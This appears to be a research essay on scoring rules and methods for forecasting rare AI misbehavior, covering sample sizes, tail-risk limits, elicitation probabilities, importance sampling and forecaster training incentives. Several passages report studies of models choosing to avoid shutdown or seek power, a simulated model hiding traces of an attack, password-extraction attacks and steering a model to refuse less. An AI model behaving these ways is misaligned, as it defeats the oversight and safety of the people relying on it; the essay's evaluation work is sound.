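Suppose a harm occurs once in 7 million replies, the real sample has 700,000 replies, and the scoring rule adds half a case to the observed count. The expected number of cases is 0.1, so about 90% of such samples contain none and are scored as half a case. A forecaster who reports the true rate will therefore usually appear to be five times too low, while one who reports half a case per 700,000 replies, or 1 in 1.4 million, will usually get a perfect score. On average, the true rate is off by a factor of 6.0 and the false one by a factor of 1.2. No other report has a lower average error than the false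 one, so forecasters score best by reporting five times the true rate.

| Expected number of cases | Best report ÷ true rate | Average error of the true rate | Average error of the best report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50 | 51 | 1.02 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 6.0 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 1.34 | 2.05 | 1.97 |
| 3 | 1.02 | 1.76 | 1.76 |

Averaging the logarithms of the errors doesn't help, because the best forecast to report is then the median of the smoothed rates, which for a rare harm is still equivalent to half a case.

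Smoothing also creates errors when the simulated and real samples differ in size. If a simulation of 200,000 replies and a real sample of 700,000 both contain no cases, the smoothed rates differ by a factor of 3.5, even though the samples provide no evidence that the true rates differ.

The problem is small for the 20 categories in OpenAI's study, because even the rarest, at 2.2 per 100,000, would appear about 15 times in 700,000 replies. The problem would matter a great deal for the severe harms that developers most want to forecast.

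The rule with a power of 1.5 is proper and comes close to what the team wanted. It still gives common behaviors more weight, but only in proportion to the square root of their rates.

### Two benchmarks of forecasters

Evidence from other kinds of forecasts also suggests that the choice of rule can change a ranking. In *ScoringBench*, Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel (2026) tested AI models that predict numbers from tables of data, using 101 datasets from fields such as finance, physics and engineering. The models' ranking changed with the rule, though rules from the same family tended to agree. They conclude that no rule is best for every purpose and that the choice should depend on which errors matter most. They also cite a 2013 study by Merkle and Steyvers in which rankings under the Brier and log scores had a correlation of only 0.15.

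None of these results concern AI misbehavior, and many of the differences are small. For example, the two leading models under the CRPS had average ranks of 8.72 and 8.73.

*ScoringBench* offers another way to stop a few large numbers from dominating. Landsgesell and colleagues rank the models within each dataset and then average the ranks, so every dataset counts equally. The equivalent for OpenAI's study is to count the categories each method won, and simulation won 11 of 20. But ranks ignore the size of errors. A win on violence, where simulation forecast 11.5 and the previous rate was 11.4, counts as much as a loss on calculator hacking.

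*ForecastBench-Sim* uses simulated worlds with known probabilities, but it does little to compare rules because it uses the log score for rare events and the Brier score for the others. Lee and colleagues scored the same questions under both rules in only one check, which pooled all 3,000 yes/no questions about a simulated city. More capable models did better under both rules, with a correlation between capability and accuracy of 0.80 for the log score and 0.82 for the Brier score. The two rules could still rank individual models differently despite these similar correlations.

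In a simulated strategy game, ranking models by log score on rare events nearly reversed their ranking by Brier score on events of middling probability, with a correlation of −0.70. Claude Sonnet 5 came first of 24 on rare events and 22nd on middling ones. The two rankings used different questions as well as different rules, so the rules alone can't be assumed to explain the reversal. The models overestimated the probability of rare events and underestimated that of middling ones, so a model that gave low probabilities to everything did well on the first set and badly on the second. A developer who tests forecasters only on rare harms could mistakenly reward general optimism.

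### What published data would settle the choice

A scoring rule is useful for release decisions if the forecasters it ranks highly lead to good decisions. OpenAI's published rates show when its two sets of forecasts, one from simulation and one from the previous rate, would have led to different decisions. Suppose the company would delay a release or add a safeguard if a behavior's forecast rate exceeded some threshold. The two forecasts would lead to different decisions only if the threshold lay between them.

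| Category | Thresholds at which the decisions differ, per 100,000 | Forecast that leads to the right decision |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 to 267.7 | Previous rate |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 to 198.2 | Simulation |
| Hate | 17.9 to 25.1 | Simulation |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 to 11.0 | Previous rate |
| Extremism | 0.9 to 1.3 | Simulation |

The paper doesn't give the rates at which OpenAI would have acted, so nobody outside the company can tell which of these errors mattered. If OpenAI would have acted on calculator hacking at 5 per 100,000, the simulation's error was serious. If it would have acted only at 50 per 100,000, neither forecast would have led it to the wrong decision.

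A developer would therefore help most by publishing the rate in each category at which it would change its plans, with rough estimates of how bad it would be to act needlessly or fail to act. It would have to publish these before the release, because afterwards it could choose a threshold that excuses any forecast. To tell forecasting errors from labeling errors, outsiders would also need the number of flagged replies and the sample size behind each rate, and the results of human checks on the graders.

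Williams and colleagues found that the rate of misbehavior in the typical category varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than from one model to the next, although changes to ChatGPT's instructions during the deployments may explain some of this. Weekly figures would show whether a forecast was wrong or was just scored on an unusual two weeks.

A developer can measure real rates of misbehavior only for models it releases. If a high forecast persuades the company to hold a model back, nobody learns whether the forecast was right, so the published record will contain too few of the high forecasts that changed a decision. Releasing the model to a small group of users would supply some of the missing outcomes, at least for behaviors common enough to appear there.

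A judge needs several forecasters to find out which rule ranks them best, and outside teams could supply competing forecasts. Williams and colleagues repeated their simulation with 100,000 conversations per model from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Anyone with access to a new model before its release could make forecasts this way. The WildChat forecasts had an average multiplicative error of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for simulations that used OpenAI's own recent conversations. In 63.9% of cases, they correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more.

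## Judging forecasts when the harmful action has not yet been seen

The rarest of the 20 behaviors in OpenAI's study was common enough to appear about 15 times in 700,000 replies. A harm that occurs once in 10 million replies has a 93% chance of not appearing in a sample of 700,000. Developers worry most about harms this rare, so a judge may have to score forecasts on a record that contains no examples of the harm.

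Until the harm occurs, every proper scoring rule gives the lowest forecast the best score, so a forecast of zero scores at least as well as a correct forecast of 1 in 10 million.

Under the log score, at least, the correct forecast does only slightly worse than a forecast of zero when no harm has been seen. Over a million harmless responses, it scores 0.1 worse, while a forecast of 1 in 10,000 scores 100 worse. A record with no harmful responses can therefore rule out forecasts that are much too high, but it is almost no help in choosing among the low ones.

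### How many cases a judge needs

Suppose a harm has a true rate of 1 in 10,000. One forecaster predicts that rate and another predicts 1 in 100,000. The first has the better expected score under any strictly proper rule, but the second can score better by chance in a small sample. A common standard is to collect enough cases that the expected difference between their scores is two standard errors, or twice the typical size of the chance variation in that difference.

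Under the log score, the correct forecaster gains 2.3 on each harm case and loses 0.00009 on each harmless response. The average lead is 0.00014 per response, with a standard deviation of 0.023. Over N responses, the lead grows in proportion to N and the chance variation in proportion to √N, so the judge needs

N = (2 × 0.023/0.00014)² ≈ 108,000

A sample of that size contains about 11 harm cases on average. Under the Brier score, the same calculation gives about 198,000 responses, with 20 harm cases.

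The rules need different sample sizes because the forecasters tie at different harm rates, about 1 in 25,600 under the log score and 1 in 18,200 under the Brier score. The rate for the Brier score is closer to the true rate, so bad luck is more likely to put the wrong forecaster ahead under that score.

The log score loses its advantage if the lower forecast is correct. The table gives the number of responses needed in both cases, including for the ratio score and the rule with a power of 1.5.

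| Rule | Truth 1 in 10,000, wrong forecast 1 in 100,000 | Truth 1 in 100,000, wrong forecast 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Brier | 198,000 | 20,000 |
| Log | 108,000 | 47,000 |
| Power of 1.5 | 86,000 | 86,000 |
| Ratio | 72,000 | 165,000 |

The figures in the last column are rough because those samples contain fewer than two harm cases on average. They also make the Brier score look better than it is. The Brier score gives the lower forecast a better score whenever 20,000 responses contain at most one harm case, which would happen 41% of the time even if the true rate were 1 in 10,000.

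If the harm occurs in 1 in 10 million responses and the wrong forecast puts it at 1 in 100 million, every figure in the first column is 1,000 times larger. The judge then needs about 108 million responses under the log score and 198 million under the Brier score, though these would still include only about 11 and 20 harm cases. By comparison, OpenAI's audit for new kinds of misbehavior had a detection limit of about 3 per 100,000.

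A widely used model would quickly produce enough responses to check a forecast of a rare harm. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that ChatGPT receives more than 2.5 billion messages a day. At that volume, a harm that occurs once in 10 million responses would happen about 250 times a day. But someone would have to find the harmful responses among the harmless ones, and by then the harm would already be done.

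The ratio score is more sensitive because it penalizes a tenfold underestimate by the same amount however rare the harm is. But it also varies more by chance, so the judge still needs 72 million responses.

Pooling different harms helps more. If a forecaster gives each of 100 harms a probability of 1 in 10 million, and the judge checks every response for all of them, about 1.1 million responses are enough under the log score. This tests whether the forecaster's small probabilities are right overall, but not whether any particular one is. It also assumes the harms occur independently, and harms with a shared cause would not.

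### A limit that more data doesn't remove

As with extreme weather, a forecast of how bad an outcome could be can have the wrong tail and still score almost as well as the true distribution. Brehmer and Strokorb's *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* (2019) gives a short proof.

Let G be the true distribution of damage and F a distribution with a heavier tail, which gives extreme damage much more probability. A forecaster reports a blend, with a small share λ of F and the rest of G. Brehmer and Strokorb show that

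excess loss of the blend ≤ λ/(1 − λ) × (excess loss of forecasting G if F were true)

The proof uses only propriety. If outcomes followed the blend, forecasting the blend would do at least as well as forecasting G. So the blend's advantage over G on the small share of outcomes from F must at least offset its disadvantage on outcomes from G. On the outcomes from F, the blend's advantage over G can be no larger than that of a forecast of F itself.

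Suppose backups prevent an AI agent from ever destroying more than 100 hours of work, and a forecaster blends the true distribution with a one-in-a-million share of a distribution that has no upper limit. If the second factor in the formula is 5, the blend's excess loss is at most 0.000005, although its worst case is infinitely bad.

The worst possible outcome is what Brehmer and Strokorb call a max-functional, a quantity whose value for a mixture of two distributions is the larger of their two values, however small either one's share is. Another is the extreme value index of a heavy-tailed distribution, which is larger when the probability of extreme outcomes falls more slowly. They prove that no scoring function gives its best expected score only to the correct value of a max-functional. Under mild conditions, a max-functional also can't be calculated from any finite list of quantities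 that a judge can score.

A judge can avoid the theorem by asking a less extreme question, such as what level of damage 1 task in 1,000 will exceed. This level is a quantile, and valid scores exist for quantiles. Brehmer and Strokorb warn that even a valid score may vary too much to be useful in samples of realistic size. For yes/no harms, the theorem matters little and sample size is the main obstacle.

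### Scoring a probability instead of an outcome

One response is a poor measure of how risky a prompt is, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the probability that a prompt produces a given behavior, called its elicitation probability. This can be above zero even if no response so far has been harmful.

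If the judge has measured the probability r that a prompt produces harm, they can replace a proper score's loss on a single outcome with r · L(p, 1) + (1 − r) · L(p, 0). The expected loss stays the same, so the rule is still proper, but the forecaster's score no longer depends on which response the model gave.

How much it helps to measure a prompt's chance of producing the harm depends on how the risk is spread over prompts. If every prompt has a 1-in-10-million chance, an exact measurement on one prompt gives the overall rate. If 1 prompt in 10 million always produces the harm and the others never do, nearly every measurement is zero and doesn't help the judge evaluate the forecast.

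Jones and colleagues' method is for cases in between. It measures the elicitation probability of each prompt in a small test and converts each of the ten largest probabilities, r, to a score of −ln(−ln r). It then fits a straight line relating these scores to the logarithm of the fraction of prompts that score at least as high, and extends the line to rarer prompts. Suppose the riskiest 1 in 100 prompts have probabilities of at least 10⁻¹⁶ and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 have at least 10⁻⁸. The exponent halves each time the prompts become ten times rarer, so the forecast for the riskiest prompt in 100,000 is about 10⁻², or 1%.

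They tested this on requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. An AI model wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance. From tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast three quantities:

- the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts
- the share of prompts with a probability above some threshold
- the chance of at least one harmful output among 10,000 to 500,000 prompts

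The error is the absolute difference between the base-10 logarithms of the forecast and the measured value, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten. The table compares the average errors with those of a simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores. The last two rows are for tests of 1,000 prompts.

| Quantity forecast | Extrapolation from the ten largest | Bell curve |
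|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a threshold | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, gives a more encouraging result, with 86% of forecasts within a factor of ten when the researchers used 900 prompts to forecast the risk at 90,000. The paper's figure for forecasts of the highest probability is 72%. Some of the remaining errors must have been very large for the average to be 1.7, though they matter little if the true probability is negligible.

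The extrapolation underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. Jones and colleagues note that an unbiased method would underestimate half the time, so theirs tends to overestimate, which is the more cautious error.

Absolute error in the logarithm rewards forecasters for reporting their median. It works better here than for counts of rare misbehavior, because an elicitation probability can be positive even when a count would be zero. A judge who worries more about underestimates can ask for the 90th percentile instead and penalize each unit of underestimation nine times as heavily as a unit of overestimation, so that forecasters do best by reporting their true 90th percentile.

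Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific sentence, which takes little computation, but a model could give the same dangerous information in many other words. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled at least 100 responses to each of 10,000 prompts and looked for a keyword anywhere in the response. The forecasts were right three-quarters of the time about whether the highest probability would exceed 50%.

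They also tested misaligned actions, such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown, using multiple-choice questions under 100,000 sets of instructions. Forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by an average of 5 percentage points. The average error rose to 14 points when no instructions in the test had made the misaligned answer the more likely one, which is when a developer most needs a forecast.

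### When the riskiest prompts are of a different kind

Extrapolation can fail badly if the test lacks the kind of prompts that are riskiest in deployment. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) splits the error of Jones and colleagues' method into three main parts.

- **Noise in the ranks.** The method assumes that the highest of 1,000 scores is about a 1-in-1,000 score, but on average it lies further out. This usually makes the forecast too high, and no change to the model can remove it.
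- **Curvature.** If the true scores bend away from a straight line, the forecast can be too high or too low.
- **A missing kind of prompt.** If deployment includes a rare, risky kind of prompt that the test lacks, the forecast is too low.

The abstract of the conference version of *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* describes overestimation as typical and as the safer direction. In the preprint, Schwarzer and Niekum tested the method on real prompts that a public dataset of conversations had marked as toxic, measuring the probability that a model's response would begin with an offensive word. Here, however, the method underestimated the worst case for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to show a large error, the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60.

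A better forecasting method may not help. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that if a model's behavior on common prompts reveals little about its behavior on rare ones, nobody who sees only the common prompts can forecast the rare behavior. They propose changing the model instead. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test set and a large simulated deployment set, then adjust the model to reduce the error in forecasting its behavior on the deployment set from its behavior on the test set.

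They tested this on a model instructed never to reveal a password. Highly effective attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so a test set of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. Their training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. Ordinary safety training reduced it by less than a factor of 6, even with a statistical correction to the forecasts. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version of their training reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2.

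A model can also become more predictable by becoming more dangerous. In a run without safeguards, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of revealing the password rose from about 11% to more than 50%. The main method prevents this by ignoring adjustments that would raise a prompt's risk score. A judge should still check the level of risk as well as the forecast's accuracy.

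The training also needs examples of the rare prompts, or at least a way to sample them. This training can prepare a model for new passwords and new attacks of a familiar kind, but nobody has shown that it makes unfamiliar kinds of failure predictable.

### Looking where harm is more likely

Judges can also use fewer cases by sampling the riskiest ones more heavily. In stratified sampling, they divide the responses into groups, sample some groups more than others, and weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

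In the earlier example, 90% of harm cases came from the 1% of responses in which the model had permission to delete files. If the judge takes about 23% of the sample from that group, the estimated harm rate is as precise as one from a random sample six times as large, so the judge needs about 18,000 responses under the log score instead of 108,000. But the sample would usually contain no harm cases from responses without that permission, even though a tenth of all harm cases come from them.

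The best groups would separate harmful responses from harmless ones, but *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) notes that nobody has labels for the responses when drawing the sample. *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes* (2026) proposes grouping cases by a machine's predictions instead, then using human labels from each group to correct the machine's errors.

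Importance sampling goes further by drawing responses from a different source in which harm is common. If a harmful response is a million times as likely from that source as from the real model, it counts as a millionth of a harmful response. If 100 of 1,000 sampled responses are harmful and each has that weight, the estimated rate is 100 × 0.000001/1,000, or 1 in 10 million.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) use an unsafe version of the model as the source. They create it by adding a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity, which makes the model less likely to refuse. To keep the altered model close to the original, they blend the two models' word probabilities and let the original finish each response.

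They tested this on 313 harmful requests and five publicly available models. Their estimates matched those from direct sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. The direct estimates used 10,000 responses per request, and the comparison left out requests for which none of those responses was harmful, so it doesn't show whether the method is accurate for much rarer harms.

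Rewording a request often changed the estimated risk by several powers of ten. One model had a probability of about 1 in a million of answering a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, but 19% for a paraphrase. This suggests that risk is concentrated in particular wordings, which makes a forecast from a few prompts less reliable. Angell and colleagues did better with many wordings, using estimates for 30% of 7,725 paraphrases to closely forecast the highest risk among the rest.

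An altered model can also miss some of the ways in which the original would cause harm. If it gives every possible harmful response some probability, the estimate is still right on average, but most samples will give an estimate that is too low and a few will give one that is far too high. *PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) used a billion responses from a small model to test how closely such methods reproduce a model's real rare outputs. None of the methods reproduced them closely with little compute. Those that came closer also gave better estimates of how often the behavior occurred.

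Liu and colleagues, who propose a rival method, found errors of 31% to 129% when they gave Angell and colleagues' method 1,024 samples in each of three categories of harmful request. They also tested reusing the old samples after a judge widens the definition of harm. In one test, the method had an error of 3% under the original definition but underestimated by 58% under the widest one, because the altered model had rarely produced the milder cases that now counted.

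The paper's own method samples only from the original model. It pauses partway through the responses, copies those that seem to be heading toward harm, drops some of the others, and adjusts the responses' statistical weights to match. Most versions had errors of 1% to 2% under the widest definition.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate how likely a rare event is by working up to it through a series of milder ones. For example, a 1-in-10-million event can be the last of seven steps, each with a 1-in-10 chance given the one before. They used as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often models produce extremely long or repetitive responses. Their prompts are artificial, so they warn against reading the results as rates in real use. The method also needs a scale on which milder cases lead toward the severe one, which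 exists for response length but may not exist for sabotage.

### Does skill at the stand-in carry over?

Predicting elicitation probabilities well shows skill at forecasting the real harm only if the two are linked among the riskiest cases, not just ordinary ones. Suppose each prompt has a stand-in score and a true risk, and the two follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.8. About 38% of the prompts in the top 1% on the stand-in are also in the top 1% for true risk. When the cutoff is the top 1 in 10 million for both, the overlap falls to about 7%. That is still far better than chance, but much lower than a judge would expect from the overall correlation alone.

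The stand-ins used so far could fail in more specific ways. A model may refuse to write one dangerous sentence but convey the same information differently. Its answers to multiple-choice questions about shutdown may not match what it does with access to real systems. Angell and colleagues add that a capable misaligned model could produce harmful behavior that an AI grader doesn't recognize, in which case the stand-in would show the least risk when the actual risk was highest.

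*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) combines measurements of warning signs into a score and compares it with how models behave in separate, longer tasks. The predicted failures included one in which a model prepared an attack on a computer system while removing traces of its actions. The tasks were simulated, so their link to real use remains to be tested.

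A judge can use harms common enough to count to test whether forecasters who score well on the stand-in also forecast the real harm well. For behaviors with rates of 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000, the judge could rank forecasters on both the stand-in and the real outcomes. If the two rankings agree less as the behaviors become rarer, a good score on the stand-in is weak evidence of skill at forecasting behaviors with a rate of 1 in 10 million.

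After release, even ten confirmed cases of harm would help check the link between the stand-in and the harm. The judge could measure the stand-in on the prompts that led to those cases. If most of those prompts would have ranked near the top of the original test, the link holds for at least that harm. This takes far less work than labeling 108 million responses, but the cases would probably come from user reports, which leave out any harm that users didn't notice.

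## What happens when forecasters are trained or paid by the score

A scoring rule affects how forecasters make their forecasts when a company trains an AI model to minimize the score or a tournament pays people according to it. It has no such effect when a judge only scores finished forecasts. When forecasters are trained or paid by the score, strict propriety guarantees less than it seems to.

### What a limited forecaster learns

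*Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues, 2025) explains that training on any strictly proper scoring rule will lead a model to the true probabilities if it can express them and has enough data. Real models can't express them exactly and have too little data, so their errors depend on which rule they are trained on.

The earlier file-deletion example shows how large the differences can be. In that example, 90 of the 100 harm cases came from the 1% of responses where the model had permission to delete files. A crude forecaster might notice the permission but always forecast a rate exactly ten times higher for those responses than for the others, when the true ratio is about 900. If training can adjust only the overall level of its forecasts, the best level depends on the scoring rule. The table shows the level that minimizes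 each rule's expected loss, with all rates per 100,000 responses.

| Rule used in training | Forecast with permission | Forecast without permission | Average forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 457 | 46 | 50 |
| Log | 92 | 9.2 | 10 |
| Ratio | 19 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| True rates | 900 | 1.0 | 10 |

If the forecaster could set its two forecasts separately, all three rules would lead it to the true rates. Because it can't, training on the ratio score makes it underestimate the dangerous responses by a factor of 47, even though that score puts the most weight on small probabilities. This happens because the ratio score penalizes an error by a given factor equally on every response, and the ordinary responses outnumber the dangerous ones by 99 to 1. Training on the Brier score makes the forecaster accurate to within a factor of two on the dangerous responses, but it overestimates the ordinary ones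 by a factor of 45. A judge could reasonably use the ratio score to compare finished forecasts but not to train this forecaster.

### One model, five rewards

Turtel and colleagues tested the choice of scoring rule directly in August 2026 by training the language model GPT-OSS-120B separately on each of five proper rules, using the same 7,076 yes/no questions about news events. For each question, the model read news from before a cutoff date and produced eight answers, each with its own reasoning and probability. The training method, Dr. GRPO, makes an answer more likely if it scored better than the average of the eight, and less likely if it scored worse.

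The rules were the log, Brier and spherical scores, Beta(2,8) and Beta(8,8). Beta(8,8) concentrates on thresholds near 50%. The spherical score divides the probability given to what happened by √(p² + (1 − p)²). The table gives the results on 965 new questions. Calibration error is the average gap between forecasts and observed frequencies, and the ranking measure is the area under the ROC curve. Lower is better in every column except the last.

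| Rule used in training | Log score | Brier score | Calibration error | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.513 | 0.1653 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Brier | 0.519 | 0.1648 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Spherical | 0.527 | 0.1680 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.522 | 0.1677 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.554 | 0.1731 | 0.095 | 0.737 |
| No training | 0.559 | 0.1861 | 0.110 | 0.725 |

The Brier-trained model had the best Brier score and ranking, and the log-trained model had the best log score and calibration. But the Brier-trained model led on the Brier score by only 0.0005, and that lead reversed when Turtel and colleagues trained three new models on each rule. The new log-trained models averaged 0.1651 on the Brier score and the Brier-trained ones 0.1662, while their average rankings were equal. Models trained on the same rule differed by up to 0.0047, more than four times the gap between the two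 averages, so these results are weak evidence that a forecaster gets good at whatever its reward measures.

The difference in the kinds of errors was more robust. According to a statistical model of the forecasts, the Brier-trained models made more use of relevant information, while the log-trained ones had less bias and less random variation. Turtel and colleagues suggest that random variation matters less when someone can average several forecasts than when they act on a single one.

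The experiment provides little evidence about rare harms, because about 27% of the training events and 28.5% of the test events happened. The researchers also clipped forecasts at 0.001, well above the rates of many harms. The full comparison used only one training run per rule. Beta(2,8), the one rule meant to emphasize low probabilities, gives almost no weight to those near zero. If the 7,076 events had been harms that each had a 1-in-10,000 chance of happening, there would have been about an even chance that none happened, in which case training on every question would have pushed the model's forecast down.

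### When the training method distorts the reward

The method used to train a forecaster on its scores can cancel the benefit of a proper scoring rule. GRPO, a common method for training language models to reason, subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score, then divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. A variant called Dr. GRPO subtracts the average but skips the division.

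Suppose half the answers in a group give harm a probability of 1 in 5,000 and half give it 1 in 20,000. The lower forecast's log score is better by 0.00015 on a harmless response, and the higher forecast's is better by 1.39 on a harm case. Dividing by the standard deviation makes these two differences the same size, apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero. Each harmless response then pushes the model toward the lower forecast as strongly as a harm case pushes it toward the higher one, so the model learns to give the lower forecast whenever harm occurs less than half the time.

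Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, found this pattern in an artificial test with 20 categories of questions, each with its own true probability. A forecaster trained using standard GRPO with a log reward gave 1%, the lowest forecast available, to every category with a true probability below 50%, and 99% to every category above it. Without the division, its forecasts were well calibrated. They then trained a small language model to predict the results of gene-editing experiments. Its calibration error was 0.29 with the division and 0.04 without it. Its yes-or-no accuracy was about the same either way, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

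The problem extends beyond the log score. In *ALPHABET* (2026), Ye, Zhang and colleagues trained AI agents to search the news and forecast events, some with more than two possible outcomes. They prove that, for large groups, the division shifts the target of training. The new target is the true probability of each outcome divided by the standard deviation of the scores the group would get if that outcome occurred, rescaled so that the results add up to 1. In their experiments, the division worsened both the Brier and log scores, whichever of the two served as the reward, but didn't significantly change accuracy.

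Neither study included events as rare as 1 in 10,000, but the distortion would probably be worse for them. In the group of forecasts above, Ye and colleagues' formula gives a target of about 1 in 90 million if the true rate is 1 in 10,000. To avoid this, a developer only has to subtract the average and leave out the division, as Turtel and colleagues did.

Ye and colleagues also measured separately how much the reward improved a model's ability to find evidence and its ability to turn evidence into probabilities. When the trained and untrained models read the same articles, the trained model's Brier score was better by about 0.06. Other AI models scored only 0.011 to 0.012 better when they read articles found by the trained model instead of articles found by the untrained one. Most of the benefit therefore came from turning evidence into probabilities. For rare AI misbehavior, finding the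 evidence may be the harder part, because a forecaster has to decide which prompts to test.

### Training on extreme winds

Weather researchers have trained forecasting models on scores that emphasize extreme values. In *Improving probabilistic forecasts of extreme wind speeds by training statistical post-processing models* (2024), Wessel, Ferro and colleagues trained statistical models to correct the UK Met Office's two-day wind forecasts at 124 weather stations. They compared training on the ordinary CRPS with training on the threshold-weighted CRPS, which counted only wind speeds above a high threshold at each station.

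With the threshold at the 90th percentile, weighted training improved the weighted score on new data by about 1.3% on average and by at most 2.5%. It worsened the ordinary CRPS by 3.6% or 2.9%, depending on which shape of wind distribution the models assumed. With the threshold at the 80th percentile, it improved the weighted score by about 0.8% on average.

Adding 20 times the weighted score to the ordinary one kept nearly all of the gain for the first type of model and reduced the overall loss from 3.6% to 1.6%. Blending the forecasts of two separately trained models also kept most of the gain and avoided most of the loss, and it lets users change the balance without retraining either model.

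Weighted training also needed a lot of data. It helped little when the researchers trained on a single station's records, and it helped consistently only when they pooled enough stations. In the 21 months of training data, a station would have had roughly 64 days above its 90th percentile, and few developers have that many confirmed cases of any severe misbehavior.

The researchers also tried multiplying the CRPS by a weight that rises with the observed wind speed, which makes the score improper. This improved the CRPS by 26% on the windiest cases. But the model predicted extreme winds far too often, and its Brier score for whether they would occur was 18% worse. An AI developer who multiplies a forecasting model's loss after each incident would create the same forecaster's dilemma in training and teach the model to overpredict incidents.

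Wessel and colleagues (2025) tried to correct the tail more directly by adding a penalty for poor tail calibration to the CRPS. They forecast wind speed three days ahead and targeted winds above 12.5 meters per second, which made up about 2.5% of observations. The table shows how two additions to the CRPS changed a simple model's results compared with training on the CRPS alone.

| Change in | Tail-calibration penalty | Threshold-weighted CRPS |
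|---|---|---|
| Tail calibration error | 65% lower | 45% lower |
| Overall calibration error | 187% higher | 14% higher |
| CRPS | 4.8% worse | 0.1% worse |
| Threshold-weighted CRPS | 1.2% worse | 0.1% better |

The weighted score achieved about two-thirds of the improvement in tail calibration with a small fraction of the downside. More flexible models, including neural networks, also had poorly calibrated tails when trained on the CRPS alone, so a developer can't assume that the choice of reward won't matter for a more powerful forecaster. But training with either the penalty or the weighted score requires cases in the tail, and these winds are 250 times as common as a 1-in-10,000 harm.

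### Prizes for the best forecasters

People who earn money or status from a score may also aim for something other than the lowest expected loss, such as finishing in the top few places. In *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, Sempere and Lawsen (2021) simulated a tournament with five numerical questions, in which a forecaster who knew the true distributions competed with 30 others. That forecaster reached the top three 13.5% of the time by reporting honestly and 17.3% of the time by misreporting the spread of two forecasts.

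Honest forecasting is an even worse strategy for winning when events are rare. For example, a tournament might cover ten kinds of harm, each with an independent 1% chance of occurring after a model's release, and award the prize to the forecaster with the lowest total log loss. The table compares three forecasters, each of whom gives all ten harms the same probability.

| Forecast for each harm | Total loss if no harm occurs | Total loss if one harm occurs |
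|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | Infinite |
| 1% (the truth) | 0.10 | 4.70 |
| 10% | 1.05 | 3.25 |

The forecaster who says 0% wins if no harm occurs, which is 90.4% of the time, and the one who says 10% wins the other 9.6%. The honest forecaster never wins, even though the 10% forecaster's average loss is more than twice the honest forecaster's. The winners are the same under the Brier score. In a field of 100 forecasters, a 9.6% chance at the prize is nearly ten times an equal share, so saying 10% is an attractive strategy. A company that hired the winner after an incident would get someone who exaggerates every risk tenfold.

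Asking more questions helps because luck then matters less. With 1,000 such harms, about 10 would occur on average, and about 40 would have to occur for the 10% forecaster to beat the honest one. For harms with a 1-in-10,000 chance, the organizer would need about 100,000 questions to expect 10 to occur. Sempere and Lawsen also suggest awarding the prize by lottery, with more tickets for better scores. Honesty remains the best strategy only if each forecaster's chance of winning rises in direct proportion to any improvement in their score. If the chance rises much faster near the top, forecasters again have an incentive to gamble.

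The way a platform averages scores over time can also make a proper rule improper. In 2021, the forecasting site Good Judgment Open averaged each forecaster's daily Brier scores over the time until a question closed. Sempere and Lawsen consider an event that has a 10% chance of happening within two weeks and otherwise won't happen that year. If it happens, the question closes and the first two weeks determine the whole score. If it doesn't, the question stays open all year and those weeks count for only 2/52 of the score. Forecasters therefore get the best expected score by reporting 74% during those two weeks. If the true chance is 1%, they should still report 21%. Questions about the first serious incident after a release have this structure. Dividing the total by the question's planned length, even when it closes early, fixes the problem.

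Competition also discourages forecasters from sharing what they know. One top-ten forecaster on Metaculus told Sempere and Lawsen that they had commented less after realizing that sharing didn't benefit them. This is a serious problem in AI safety, where an explanation of how a model might fail could be more useful than the forecast. Sempere and Lawsen propose paying a group according to its joint score, so that its members gain by sharing information.

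### When a warning prevents the harm

A forecast of dangerous behavior is most useful if someone acts on it, but the action can make the forecast look wrong. For example, a forecaster might warn of a 20% chance that a new agent will sabotage a customer's work. If the developer then adds a safeguard that reduces the risk to 1%, and no sabotage occurs, the forecaster loses 0.22 under the log score, while a rival who said 1% loses 0.01.

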